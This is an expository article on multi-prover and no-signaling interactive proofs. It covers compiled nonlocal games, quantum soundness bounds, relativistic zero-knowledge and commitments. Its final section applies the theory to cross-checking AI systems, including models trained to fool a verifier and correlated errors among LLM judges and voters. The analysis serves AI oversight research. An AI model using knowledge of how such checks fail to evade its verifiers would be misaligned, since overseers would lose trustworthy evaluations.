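To win more than three quarters of the time, the machine needs a table that depends on the encrypted question. Anyone could then attack the encryption by giving the machine a ciphertext, rewinding it, and checking whether $b_0 = b_1$. If a machine won 80 percent of the time, $b_0$ and $b_1$ would be equal at least 20 percentage points more often for encryptions of 0 than of 1. Secure encryption rules out such a gap, so a classical machine's advantage over 3/4 is negligible.

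The argument fails if the verifier sends both encrypted questions at once. An attacker who holds the second key could still collect $b_0$ and $b_1$ in two separate runs, but the first answer might differ between the runs, because the machine already has the encrypted $y$ when it computes $a$. With spooky encryption, the machine always wins this way. Kalai, Lombardi and their co-authors point out that the two-message version therefore cannot distinguish a quantum machine from a classical one.

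The verifier can repeat the protocol to distinguish more reliably between win rates of 75 and 85 percent. If it plays 2,000 rounds one after another and accepts when the machine wins at least 80 percent of them, the probability that a classical machine passes and the probability that an honest quantum machine fails are each below 1 in 20,000.

### Games too large to tabulate

For a general game, the proof turns a cheating machine into two local provers. It fixes one exchange of encrypted messages in advance, and the second prover answers each $y$ as the machine would after that exchange. For each $x$, the first prover chooses the answer that wins most often against the second prover's strategy. If these provers did noticeably worse than the machine, the machine's answers to $y$ would have to depend on the encrypted question, which would again give an attack on the encryption.

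This attack, however, requires finding the first prover's best answers. Kalai, Lombardi and colleagues do this by trying every possible $a$ and storing a sample of second questions for each $x$. The attack takes about $2^{|x|+|a|}$ steps, where $|x|$ and $|a|$ are lengths in bits, multiplied by a polynomial in the security parameter. The exponential factor is 4 for CHSH, but about $10^{30}$ for a question and an answer of 50 bits each. As in the 2013 delegation scheme, the proof therefore generally requires sub-exponential security when the messages grow with the security parameter.

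Ordinary security is still enough for some large games. If the verifier plays many copies of a small two-prover game in parallel, the proof can fix the questions in all but a logarithmic number of copies and attack only the rest.

The compiler also works for $k$ provers. The verifier asks $k$ questions in turn and encrypts all but the last, each under its own key. The exponent in the attack's running time then includes the lengths of the first $k-1$ questions and answers.

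### Why a quantum machine cannot be rewound

Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring it to answer $y=0$ usually changes it. If the machine is then asked $y=1$, its answer need not match the one it would have given if asked $y=1$ first. The table of $b_0$ and $b_1$ therefore need not exist. This is why the honest quantum machine can win more than three quarters of the time, but it leaves open how often a dishonest quantum machine can win, which matters to a client who wants to delegate quantum computations.

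The machine's state after its first answer, $a$, replaces the table. Let $\sigma_x$ be this state, averaged over the possible values of $a$. An efficient measurement that distinguished $\sigma_0$ from $\sigma_1$ would break the encryption, so the second answer's statistics cannot detectably depend on $x$. The first answer cannot depend on $y$, because the verifier has not yet sent it. These two facts make the answers no-signaling, but they do not rule out the correlations of a Popescu–Rohrlich box.

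The encryption gives a stronger guarantee because it covers every efficient measurement, including ones that the machine never makes. For CHSH, let $B_0$ and $B_1$ be the operators for the machine's two possible second measurements, as in the proof of Tsirelson's bound. Let $c_x$ be the average of $B_0B_1 + B_1B_0$ in the state $\sigma_x$. For a classical machine, this quantity is 2 when the two table entries are equal and $-2$ when they differ, so its average plays the role of $e_x$. For the sum of correlations $S$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

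$$S \le \sqrt{\big\langle (B_0+B_1)^2 \big\rangle_{\sigma_0}} + \sqrt{\big\langle (B_0-B_1)^2 \big\rangle_{\sigma_1}} = \sqrt{2 + c_0} + \sqrt{2 - c_1},$$

where the angle brackets stand for averages in the states shown. A machine that always won would have $S=4$, which requires $c_0 = 2$ and $c_1 = -2$. But a quantum computer can estimate $c_x$ efficiently by applying $B_0$ and $B_1$ under the control of an extra qubit. The encryption therefore forces $c_0$ and $c_1$ to be almost equal. If both equal $c$, the right side is at most $2\sqrt2$, which is Tsirelson's bound.

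The right side reaches $2\sqrt2$ only when $c=0$. A machine that wins as often as possible must therefore be making two maximally incompatible measurements. The verifier learns this from the answers alone. Researchers call this self-testing and use it to control what an untrusted quantum computer does.

The same idea applies to protocols that were not derived from a game. In *Computational Bell Inequalities*, Merkulov and Arnon (2025) look for a "virtual input", a value that the verifier can compute from the first part of the conversation but the machine cannot. They measure how much the machine's state leaks about this value as the largest difference between an efficient algorithm's chance of guessing it from that state and the chance of guessing it at random. In their analysis, a bound on this leak replaces the assumption that separated devices cannot signal, and only this bound relies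 on cryptography.

### Which quantum value limits the machine?

The best score of entangled provers can be defined in two ways. The tensor-product value assumes that each prover has its own physical system and measures only that. The commuting-operator value allows both provers to act on one system, provided that each of the first prover's measurements commutes with each of the second's. The two definitions agree for finite-dimensional systems, but MIP* = RE implies that the commuting-operator value is higher for some games, so an upper bound by that value is weaker.

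Natarajan and Zhang proved the first bound, for the CHSH game, in *Bounding the Quantum Value of Compiled Nonlocal Games* (2023). They also gave a second proof that extends an argument by Rohrlich. *A Computational Tsirelson's Theorem for the Value of Compiled XOR Games* (2024) and *Quantum bounds for compiled XOR games and $d$-outcome CHSH games* (2024) then covered XOR games, in which only the XOR of the one-bit answers matters. Tsirelson had shown that the two quantum values are equal for XOR games, so these results did not need to distinguish between them.

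Kulpe, Malavolta and colleagues extended the result to every two-player game in *A bound on the quantum value of all compiled nonlocal games* (2024). They start from an ideal case in which $\sigma_x$ is exactly the same for every $x$, and treat this common state as half of a larger entangled state. Each way of splitting the common state into cases by the first answer then corresponds to a measurement on the other half. A first prover in a separate room could hold that other half and choose its measurement according to $x$, and the answers would have the same statistics as the machine's.

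Real encryption makes the states only nearly the same, and only for efficient tests. The machine may also use a larger quantum system as the keys get longer. Kulpe and colleagues therefore study the limit as the security parameter goes to infinity. The differences vanish in this limit, but the limiting strategy may be infinite-dimensional, so they can show only that it is a commuting-operator strategy. So no efficient quantum machine can beat the commuting-operator value by any fixed amount, such as 0.01, once the keys are long enough.

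This theorem does not give the key length needed, which Cui, Falor and colleagues (2025) consider a serious gap for cryptography. In July 2025, their paper, *A convergent sum-of-squares hierarchy for compiled nonlocal games*, and *Quantitative Quantum Soundness for Bipartite Compiled Bell Games*, by Klep, Paddock and colleagues (2025), independently gave more precise bounds. Both papers adapt the Navascués–Pironio–Acín hierarchy, a standard sequence of optimisation problems that give increasingly tight upper bounds on the commuting-operator value. If some level of the hierarchy bounds the entangled provers' winning probability at 0.9, an efficient machine wins the compiled game with probability at most 0.9 plus a negligible amount.

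The negligible amount may depend on the level of the hierarchy, so if the hierarchy reaches the commuting-operator value only in the limit, we cannot conclude that the machine's advantage over that value is negligible. Cui and colleagues show that the first level is enough for XOR games, but they know of no other interesting games where it is. Klep and colleagues obtain the tensor-product value when the best solution at some level satisfies a condition called flatness, which guarantees that the solution comes from a finite-dimensional strategy.

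With three or more players, the state after the first answer no longer contains enough information for the proof. A player in the middle receives a quantum state, gives an answer and passes on a changed state, so the proof has to follow the whole operation. Baroni, Leichtle and colleagues (2025) proved in *Bounding the asymptotic quantum value of all multipartite compiled non-local games* that the bound holds in the limit of long keys, although they note that known multiparty effects had suggested it might fail. Baroni, Klep and colleagues (2025) then gave bounds for finite key lengths in *Quantitative quantum soundness for all multipartite compiled nonlocal games*.

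| Result | Games | Value that limits the machine | Possible excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natarajan and Zhang, 2023 | CHSH | both, since they are equal | negligible |
| Two papers on XOR games, 2024 | XOR games | both, since they are equal | negligible |
| Kulpe and colleagues, 2024 | all with two players | commuting-operator | tends to 0 at an unknown rate |
| Cui and colleagues, July 2025 | all with two players | commuting-operator, if a finite level reaches it | negligible |
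| Klep and colleagues, July 2025 | all with two players | commuting-operator, if a finite level reaches it; tensor-product, if a solution is flat | negligible |
| Baroni, Leichtle and colleagues, August 2025 | any number of players | commuting-operator | tends to 0 at an unknown rate |
| Baroni, Klep and colleagues, 2025 | any number of players | commuting-operator, if a finite level reaches it; tensor-product, if a solution is flat | negligible |

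### Delegating quantum computations

These bounds let a client with an ordinary computer check the work of a quantum server. Mahadev had already shown in 2018 that this is possible if learning with errors (LWE) is hard for quantum computers. Natarajan and Zhang used the self-test in compiled CHSH to build another protocol for BQP, the class of problems that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time. Later work has mainly tried to use fewer resources, weaken the assumptions, and cover QMA, the quantum analogue of NP, where the solution is a quantum state that a quantum computer can check.

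*Compiling Any MIP\*, into a (Succinct) Classical Interactive Argument* (Huang and Kalai, October 2025) gives a compiler for every multi-prover proof with entangled provers. The compiler treats the entire conversation between the verifier and the honest provers as one quantum circuit whose input is the provers' shared state, rather than hiding questions with encryption as KLVY does. If the statement is false, no shared state makes this circuit accept with high probability, because each honest prover's operations act only on its own part of the state. The server therefore only has to prove that it has a state the circuit accepts. To do so, it sends a short classical commitment to the state and later reveals the results of measurements the client chooses. Since the circuit keeps the provers' systems separate, this approach avoids the commuting-operator value.

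The protocol needs LWE to be sub-exponentially hard for quantum computers. The number of rounds, the total communication and the client's running time are all polynomial in the security parameter $\lambda$, except that the client also needs nearly linear time to read the statement. The server's running time is polynomial in that of the honest provers if it has enough copies of their initial state and this state can be written with real numbers. MIP* = RE does not make the halting problem practical to verify, because the server still has to do the honest provers' work. Huang and Kalai note that only a client with secret information can check the proof, as in every other known protocol of this kind, and they ask whether obfuscation could make it publicly checkable.

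For ordinary NP statements, a server can give a short interactive argument by hashing a PCP, which requires only a collision-resistant hash function. Nobody knows whether QMA has a similar kind of PCP, and all the earlier short arguments for QMA relied on LWE. In June 2026, *A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* (2026) gave the first that does not. It uses two other ingredients:

- oblivious state preparation, in which a classical client gets a server to prepare a qubit without revealing which of two measurements would give a definite result;
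- collapsing hash functions, a version of collision-resistant hash functions for use against quantum attackers.

The construction uses a generalised KLVY compiler from *On the Power of Oblivious State Preparation* (2024). This compiler replaces homomorphic encryption with a "blind" protocol, an interaction in which the machine does the first prover's work without seeing the data. The number of rounds in this interaction grows with the depth of the first prover's circuit, so the 2026 paper uses a game in which that circuit is shallow. The game also has a constant gap between true and false statements, so the client doesn't need many repetitions. A further step shortens the messages in each round. In the final protocol, the number of rounds and the total communication are both polynomial in $\lambda$, however large the quantum solution is. The client's running time is the length of the statement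 multiplied by a polynomial in $\lambda$.

In *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games*, Holler and Natarajan (2026) reduce the resources the server needs for BQP computations. Mahadev's protocol needs resources that grow as $g^3$ for a circuit with $g$ gates, and an early two-prover protocol needed at least $g^{8192}$. Their protocol needs $g$ times a polylogarithmic factor if LWE is sub-exponentially hard. For a million gates, $g^3$ is $10^{18}$ and $g$ is $10^6$, though both figures omit factors that may be large.

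The new protocol builds on an older one by Anne Broadbent, in which the client sends the server random qubits, each in one of ten states. The server computes on these qubits without knowing their states, so it cannot distinguish test rounds from computation rounds. In the new protocol, the client sends no qubits. Instead, a compiled game makes the server prepare them and certifies that they are correct without revealing their states to the server. The certification error does not grow with the number of qubits, which keeps the protocol efficient overall. In exchange, the client needs more rounds than the two in Mahadev's protocol, and the number grows with the depth of the circuit, counted in layers of one type of gate.

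## Can distance and timing enforce the absence of signals?

Encryption keeps the questions separate only as long as nobody can break it. Physical distance works against provers with any amount of computing power, because no signal travels faster than light. A verifier can place the provers far apart and accept only answers that return before light could have carried one prover's question to the other. Physicists call two events spacelike separated if light could not travel from either one to the other.

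The simplest arrangement has an agent of the verifier next to each prover. Suppose the two agents are a distance $d$ apart. They send their questions at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, receive the answers at times $t_1'$ and $t_2'$, and check that

$$t_2' - t_1 < \frac{d}{c} \quad\text{and}\quad t_1' - t_2 < \frac{d}{c},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The first condition means that the second prover's answer arrived before any signal sent along with the first question could have reached the second agent. The other condition does the same for the first prover's answer. If both questions go out at the same moment, each answer simply has to come back within $d/c$.

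Light needs about 3.3 microseconds (µs) per kilometre, which gives these limits:

| Distance between stations | Time for question and answer |
| --- | --- |
| 60 m | 0.2 µs |
| 10 km | 33 µs |
| 12,700 km, the Earth's diameter | 42 milliseconds |
| 300,000 km, over three quarters of the way to the Moon | 1 second |

A 3 GHz processor completes about 100,000 clock cycles in 33 µs. Provers that need a full second to answer can't be placed far enough apart on Earth. But the time limit applies only after the question arrives, so a prover can compute for any length of time beforehand. Distance therefore suits proofs in which the provers can prepare a table of answers and look up the one they need.

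Within a round, enforcing distance and timing makes the answers no-signaling but does not make them local, since the provers may still share random strings and entangled particles. With more than two provers, the distance between the closest pair sets the time limit.

### Bell tests as measurements of separation

Physicists have enforced this condition in loophole-free Bell tests, which check whether two separated devices can exceed the local limit $S = 2$ in the CHSH game. Earlier tests left two loopholes. If the devices are too close together, a signal could carry one device's measurement setting to the other before it responds. Spacelike separation closes this loophole. The other arises when experimenters discard trials in which a detector registers nothing, which gives the devices the same freedom as provers that may abort on unfavorable questions. Efficient detectors or a rule that counts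 every trial close it.

The required distance depends on how long the slowest device takes to respond. *Bell nonlocality* (2013) estimated that photon detectors with response times of about a microsecond would have to be about 300 m apart. Two years later, Bas Hensen and colleagues in Delft reported the first loophole-free test, using electron spins in two diamonds 1.3 km apart. Light takes 4.3 µs to travel that distance, longer than the 3.7 µs it took to read out a spin. In 245 trials they measured $S = 2.42 \pm 0.20$. *The future of secure communications* (2025) also lists tests with photons and one with two atoms 398 m apart. In 2023, Simon Storz and colleagues reported a test with superconducting circuits joined by a 30-metre link. According to *Complete Self-Testing of a System of Remote Superconducting Qubits* (2024), the answers from such a system can certify its entangled state even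 if the devices are untrusted.

| System | Distance | Light needs | Measured $S$ | Chance of winning CHSH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electron spins, 2015 | 1.3 km | 4.3 µs | 2.42 | 80.3% |
| Atoms, 2017 | 398 m | 1.3 µs | 2.22 | 77.8% |
| Superconducting circuits, 2023 | 30 m | 0.1 µs | 2.07 | 75.9% |

Local provers win at most 75 percent of the time. The experiments therefore show that a verifier can enforce the time limit in practice, and that provers who respect it can still beat a test designed for local provers.

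### Proving a colouring without revealing it

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Ben-Or and colleagues introduced the second prover in 1988 partly to make such proofs possible for every NP problem without assuming that any computation is hard. Early versions needed too much communication to fit into the time that light allows. Crépeau, Massenet and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP*, reduced each prover's reply to two trits, a trit being a number from 0 to 2. Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, simplified the protocol and carried it out. The provers claim to know a proper colouring of a graph with the colours 0, 1 and 2:

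1. Before each round, the provers shuffle the three colours at random. They split the colour $c_v$ of every corner $v$ into two random labels with $\ell_v^0 + \ell_v^1 = c_v$ modulo 3.
2. Each agent sends its prover an edge and a bit $b$. The prover replies with the labels $\ell^b$ of the edge's two ends.
3. In a fifth of the rounds, the agents send the same edge with opposite bits. They add the two labels for each end, which gives its colour, and check that the colours differ.
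4. In the remaining rounds, they send the same bit and two edges that share a corner, and check that the labels for that corner agree.

For example, if the endpoints of an edge have colours 0 and 1, their labels might be 2 and 0 for one bit and 1 and 1 for the other. Either set alone is random. Both sets together show only that the endpoints have different colours, and the next round uses a new shuffle.

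On a graph with $m$ edges that has no proper colouring, local provers pass $5mk$ rounds with probability at most $e^{-k}$. Alikhani and colleagues used a graph with 588 vertices and 1,097 edges, so $k = 100$ takes about 550,000 rounds. They ran the protocol in two seconds with the stations 390 m apart and in one second with the stations 60 m apart. The provers' calculation takes 8 nanoseconds, and most of the remaining time goes into converting signals between electronic and optical form. Alikhani and colleagues expect that, with specialised chips, the stations could be about a metre apart.

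In *Quantum-Safe Identity Verification using Relativistic Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, Ma, Kon and colleagues (2025) reduced the required distance to 30 m and ran the protocol between two rooms 40 m apart in a bank's offices. They propose it for cash machines, where the customer's card would be one prover and the bank's server the other. But soundness protects the verifier only against false statements, and a customer's graph always has a proper colouring. The bank needs a stronger guarantee, that the card holds the colouring. In *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security*, Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore consider it premature to use their own protocol or earlier ones for identification.

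Distance alone does not make this proof sound, because no-signaling provers can pass every test on any graph, even when the statement is false. If the agents send equal bits, the provers' labels agree at every shared corner. If the agents send the same edge with opposite bits, the labels add up to a random pair of different colours. Each prover's own two labels are uniformly random whatever the questions are, so they reveal nothing about the other prover's question.

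The soundness of the experiments therefore also depends on the assumption that the provers share no entanglement. Ma and colleagues consider this reasonable for now, since a bank card cannot store entangled particles for long. Nobody has proved the protocol secure against entangled provers, although there is no known way for them to cheat in it.

Variants with such a proof are far too slow. In one, a third prover has to repeat the answers of one of the other two, and the best bound available to Alikhani and colleagues required about $2 \times 10^{18}$ rounds. At one round per microsecond, that is about 67,000 years. Ma and colleagues built a three-prover set-up, but only to measure its speed. They also proved a bound for a modified two-prover protocol, but entangled provers fail each round with a probability of only about $1/m^8$, so a graph with 1,000 edges would need about $10^{26}$ rounds.

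### Commitments at a distance

A commitment lets the provers fix a bit that the verifier cannot read until they open it (hiding) and that they cannot change once they have committed (binding). In a standard scheme for two provers, the verifier sends the first prover a random $n$-bit string $s$. The prover replies with $x = w$ to commit to 0, or with $x = w \oplus s$ to commit to 1, where $w$ is a random string known only to the provers. The second prover later opens the commitment by revealing $w$.

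The reply hides the bit because $w$ is random. To open the commitment either way, the second prover would seem to need both $x$ and $x \oplus s$, and therefore $s$. It must open the commitment before a signal carrying $s$ could reach it at the speed of light, which takes 33 µs over 10 km. The provers can make the commitment last longer by taking turns committing to the string that opens the previous commitment. In 2016, Verbanis and colleagues sustained a commitment for 24 hours within Geneva.

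The argument for binding assumes that the second prover has both possible answers ready at once. With Popescu–Rohrlich boxes, it needs only one. For each position $i$, the first prover puts in $s_i$ and answers with the output $x_i$. The second prover decides at the last moment which bit $b$ to open, puts it into every box, and gets $w_i$ with

$$x_i \oplus w_i = s_i \wedge b,$$

which is exactly what the verifier checks.

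Fehr and Fillinger (2015), in *Multi-Prover Commitments Against Non-Signaling Attacks*, proved that every two-prover commitment with a single round of questions has this weakness. For a scheme like the one above, the proof is short. Let $p_b(x,w \mid s)$ be the distribution of the honest provers' answers when they commit to $b$. Dishonest provers can use the same distribution but treat $b$ as a question that the second prover receives only at opening. This strategy is no-signaling because the distribution of $x$ does not depend on $b$, since the commitment hides the bit, and the distribution of $w$ does not depend on $s$, since honest provers don't communicate. It opens either bit as reliably as honest provers would. For any single-round scheme in which commitments to 0 and 1 differ by a statistical distance of $\varepsilon$, a similar attack loses at most $5\varepsilon$. For schemes with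 more rounds, Fehr and Fillinger proved the result only for perfect hiding.

A third prover who also has to reveal $w$ restores security. Suppose the verifier asked the second prover to open 0 and the third to open 1. If both succeeded, their answers would be $x$ and $x \oplus s$, and the XOR of these is $s$, the first prover's question. The verifier never asks this, but no-signaling provers must still have answers that reveal nothing about $s$. Their chances of opening a commitment as 0 and as 1 therefore add up to at most $1 + 2^{-n}$.

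Fehr and Fillinger regard such caution as mostly of theoretical interest. The two-prover scheme is secure against entangled provers, so it is safe if quantum mechanics is correct.

Weng and colleagues use a similar commitment to make the colouring proof faster. In each round, the first prover commits to the colour of every vertex, and the second opens the colours at the two ends of a random edge. If the two committed colours are the same, the provers have to open one of them as a different colour, and entangled provers succeed with probability only slightly above 1/2. For a graph with $m$ edges, each round catches cheating provers with probability about $1/(2m)$, so $2mk$ rounds reduce the error to $e^{-k}$. Their graph has 1,097 edges, so $k = 100$ requires about 219,000 rounds.

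| Experiment | Distance | Light needs | Longest exchange | Total time | Error of at most $e^{-100}$ against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alikhani and colleagues, satellite clocks | 390 m | 1,300 ns | 840 ns | 2 s | local provers |
| Alikhani and colleagues, fibre trigger | 60 m | 200 ns | 192 ns | 1 s | local provers |
| Ma and colleagues | 40 m | 133 ns | 100 ns | 1.4 s | local provers |
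| Weng and colleagues | 300 m | 1,000 ns | 940 ns | 0.22 s | entangled provers who start from a fixed colouring |

The restriction in the last row is serious because the calculation assumes that the provers begin each round with a definite colouring and then try to alter it. Entangled provers need not have one, just as they can satisfy the 24-clause formula of Cleve and colleagues without any assignment of true and false. Weng and colleagues reply that the solution to an NP problem is classical by definition, but that definition describes an honest proof and does not limit how a dishonest prover may cheat. The proof therefore has not ruled out an attack, although this does not show that one exists. Weng and colleagues also describe their protocol as relying solely on the no-signaling principle, but their bound uses quantum mechanics. Provers limited only by no-signaling could open every commitment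 as any colour they liked.

### What the verifier still has to trust

The timing conditions depend on where the agents are. If the agents' positions and clocks are right, a prover who is secretly somewhere else gains nothing, because the longer path only delays its answers. But if the agents allow extra time for a long fibre, provers with a radio link could use that time to communicate, because light travels through glass at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Weng and colleagues warn that, in a large network, a prover might claim to be near one agent while sitting next to the other prover. In the three-prover set-up of Ma and colleagues, a single verifier in the middle sends its questions through 30-metre fibres to provers about 52 m apart. The verifier therefore has to trust that nobody intercepts the questions.

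Clock errors shorten the time available. In the 390 m experiment, satellite signals synchronised the agents to within 174 ns, in which light travels 52 m. An error that large would have used up nearly all of the 200 ns available at 60 m, so Alikhani and colleagues connected the agents by fibre there and reduced the error to 24 ns. Deliberate tampering with a clock is more dangerous than inaccuracy. At 390 m, the provers used 840 of the 1,300 ns allowed, so an attacker who delayed one agent by 460 ns without the agent noticing would be able to let a signal through.

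The agents must also keep their questions secret until they send them. In the protocol of Alikhani and colleagues, the agents coordinate their edges in advance, so a prover who could read its own agent's memory would learn about the other prover's question without any signal. In the two-prover experiment of Ma and colleagues, both agents use the AES cipher to generate a common edge from a shared seed. A prover who could predict the cipher's output would know that edge beforehand, so this implementation relies on a computational assumption. In the protocol of Weng and colleagues, the questions are independent, so the agents need no shared secret.

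### When the verifier carries the message

A single verifier who talks to every prover can become a channel between them. Crépeau and Yang (2018), in *Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs*, illustrate this with a deliberately absurd protocol. The verifier sends a random string to the first prover, passes the reply on to the second, and accepts if the second prover returns the original string. The provers can succeed without communicating directly, because the first can reply with the string itself and the verifier will deliver it to the second.

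A verifier might also help the provers in a way that is harder to notice, by taking a bit from each and sending back bits that together work like a Popescu–Rohrlich box. Neither prover would learn the other's bit, so the verifier would carry no signal between them, but the provers could use the returned bits to break a commitment.

This cannot happen in a one-round proof, because the verifier sends all its questions before it receives any answer. It matters for some older multi-round zero-knowledge proofs, in which the verifier has to carry an authenticated message from one prover to the other. Crépeau and Yang found that these protocols' soundness proofs had not shown this step to be harmless, but they do not claim that any of the protocols is unsound.

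Their remedy is to split the verifier, as in the relativistic experiments. Each prover has its own agent, and the agents agree on their questions beforehand and compare the answers only at the end. The two-prover proof for NEXP by Babai and colleagues needs almost no change, since its questions never depend on earlier answers. For zero-knowledge, Crépeau and Yang replace the carried message with encryption whose key depends on the question. If both provers receive the same question, their encrypted answers match. Otherwise, they look unrelated.

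Crépeau and Yang also ask whether a verifier who deliberately gives the provers such help could check problems outside NEXP. If the provers have no other nonlocal help, the usual upper limit seems to apply here too, because the machine that guesses the provers' answers can also simulate anything the verifier passes from one prover to another.

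## Is the absence of signals the right assumption for cross-checking AI systems?

One way to check an AI system is to question a second system and compare their answers. The two may be copies of one model, or different models trained on much the same text, so their answers are bound to be correlated. The theory of no-signaling provers suggests allowing this correlation and forbidding only signals between the systems. Its theorems are about abstract provers, so applying them to language models requires some inference.

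### Shared weights as shared randomness

If two copies of a language model run on separate, unconnected machines, each copy's answer depends on its question, its random choices while generating text, and its weights, which are the numbers set by training. The weights act like the random string that local provers share before questioning starts. Multi-prover soundness holds for every such string, so it also holds for every set of weights, including weights that someone has trained to fool the verifier. A copy might guess what the other copy was asked and use that guess in its answer, but of the two questions, only its own can affect its answer.

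In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, their theory of neural networks as provers, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) also let two provers agree beforehand on a joint strategy and a shared random signal.

Truly isolated copies are therefore local provers, and ordinary multi-prover proofs are sound against them. Requiring soundness against no-signaling provers would probably weaken the verifier for no benefit, since two local provers are believed to prove more than two no-signaling ones. The stronger requirement is useful if the provers might share entanglement, or if one machine receives several encrypted questions at once. Even with encryption, a verifier can keep a classical machine's behaviour close to local by asking one question at a time, as the rewinding argument shows.

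Correlation can help honest provers. Many multi-prover proofs require two provers to give matching answers about the same place in a long proof. If two honest copies each chose a different valid proof at random, they would fail this test, so they need a common random seed or a fixed rule for choosing.

### Why voting has no such protection

In a multi-prover proof, the verifier asks different but related questions, chosen so that no shared plan can satisfy every check when the claim is false. In a vote, every system gets the same question and the most common answer wins, so a shared plan to give the same wrong answer always succeeds. If two copies both believe that a triangle can be properly coloured with two colours, a vote between them will confirm it, while the triangle game would catch them at least one time in six.

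A majority vote among AI models depends on their errors being independent, which is a different assumption from the absence of signals. If three models each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong independently, their majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If they always err on the same questions, it is wrong 10 percent of the time. Isolating the models doesn't remove these shared errors, because they were there before the questioning started.

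Nor does adding more models, beyond a certain point. In a derivation in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), each model has a score on each question,

$$T_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_j,$$

where $U$ is common to all the models, $Z_j$ belongs to model $j$ alone, and both follow a standard normal distribution. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold that gives it an error rate of $e$. As the number of models grows, the majority's error rate approaches

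$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $e = 10$ percent and $\rho = 0.5$, the limit is 3.5 percent, however many models vote. With $\rho = 0.25$ it is about 0.5 percent.

*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the independence of evidence as an open problem. An AI system might support a claim with many arguments that look independent but come from one source, and the soundness proofs of some oversight methods assume that this does not happen. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI agents that do safety research. Their shared weights, data and training may make their mistakes more correlated than those of human researchers, so combining their results could lead to overconfident safety assessments.

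### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option:

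| Leaderboard | Same wrong option | If models chose wrong options at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HuggingFace | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% |

Models agreed on errors more often when they came from the same company or were more accurate. On Helm, sharing a company was associated with 2.2 percentage points more agreement, and an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy with about 5.5 points more. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as right when they would have made the same mistake.

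Comparing agreement on wrong answers with random choice overstates the effect of shared training. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would often pick the same one. But a vote fails in the same way whichever of these causes the agreement.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the observed rate of agreement, computed from the probabilities that the models give to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the rate expected from two independent models that are equally accurate. The measure is

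$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For example, suppose two models are each right 80 percent of the time on questions with four options. If they answered independently, they would agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3 \approx 0.65$. If they agree 75 percent of the time instead, $\kappa$ is about 0.28.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Errors were more similar in the more accurate groups. In a separate experiment, nine models judged other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation arises because better models are both more accurate and more similar to good judges. After correcting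 for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Goel and colleagues note that proving a cause would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference answers. They express the loss of information as an effective number of judges. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, this number is

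$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

On 400 pairs of responses, they found:

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
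| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three models in the third row come from rival companies, yet erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If errors were independent, a majority vote of three judges who are each 92 percent accurate would be right about 98 percent of the time, but these models' majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time. Adding more judges like them would help little, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\bar\rho$, or about 1.8. Mixing strong and weak models makes errors more independent, but the mixed panel still scored below the three strong models.

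Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the reference answers, since accurate models would all be marked wrong on those questions. Hossain and colleagues checked this for the ten small models by randomly flipping up to 10 percent of the reference labels, and the correlation hardly changed. But random flips are a weak test of the effect of labels whose mistakes several strong models can detect.

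Choosing models from different families does not reliably prevent correlated errors. Among 36 pairs of models in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), those with the same pre-training lineage agreed on 42.0 percent of shared errors, and those with different lineages on 43.9 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from other research on different questions.

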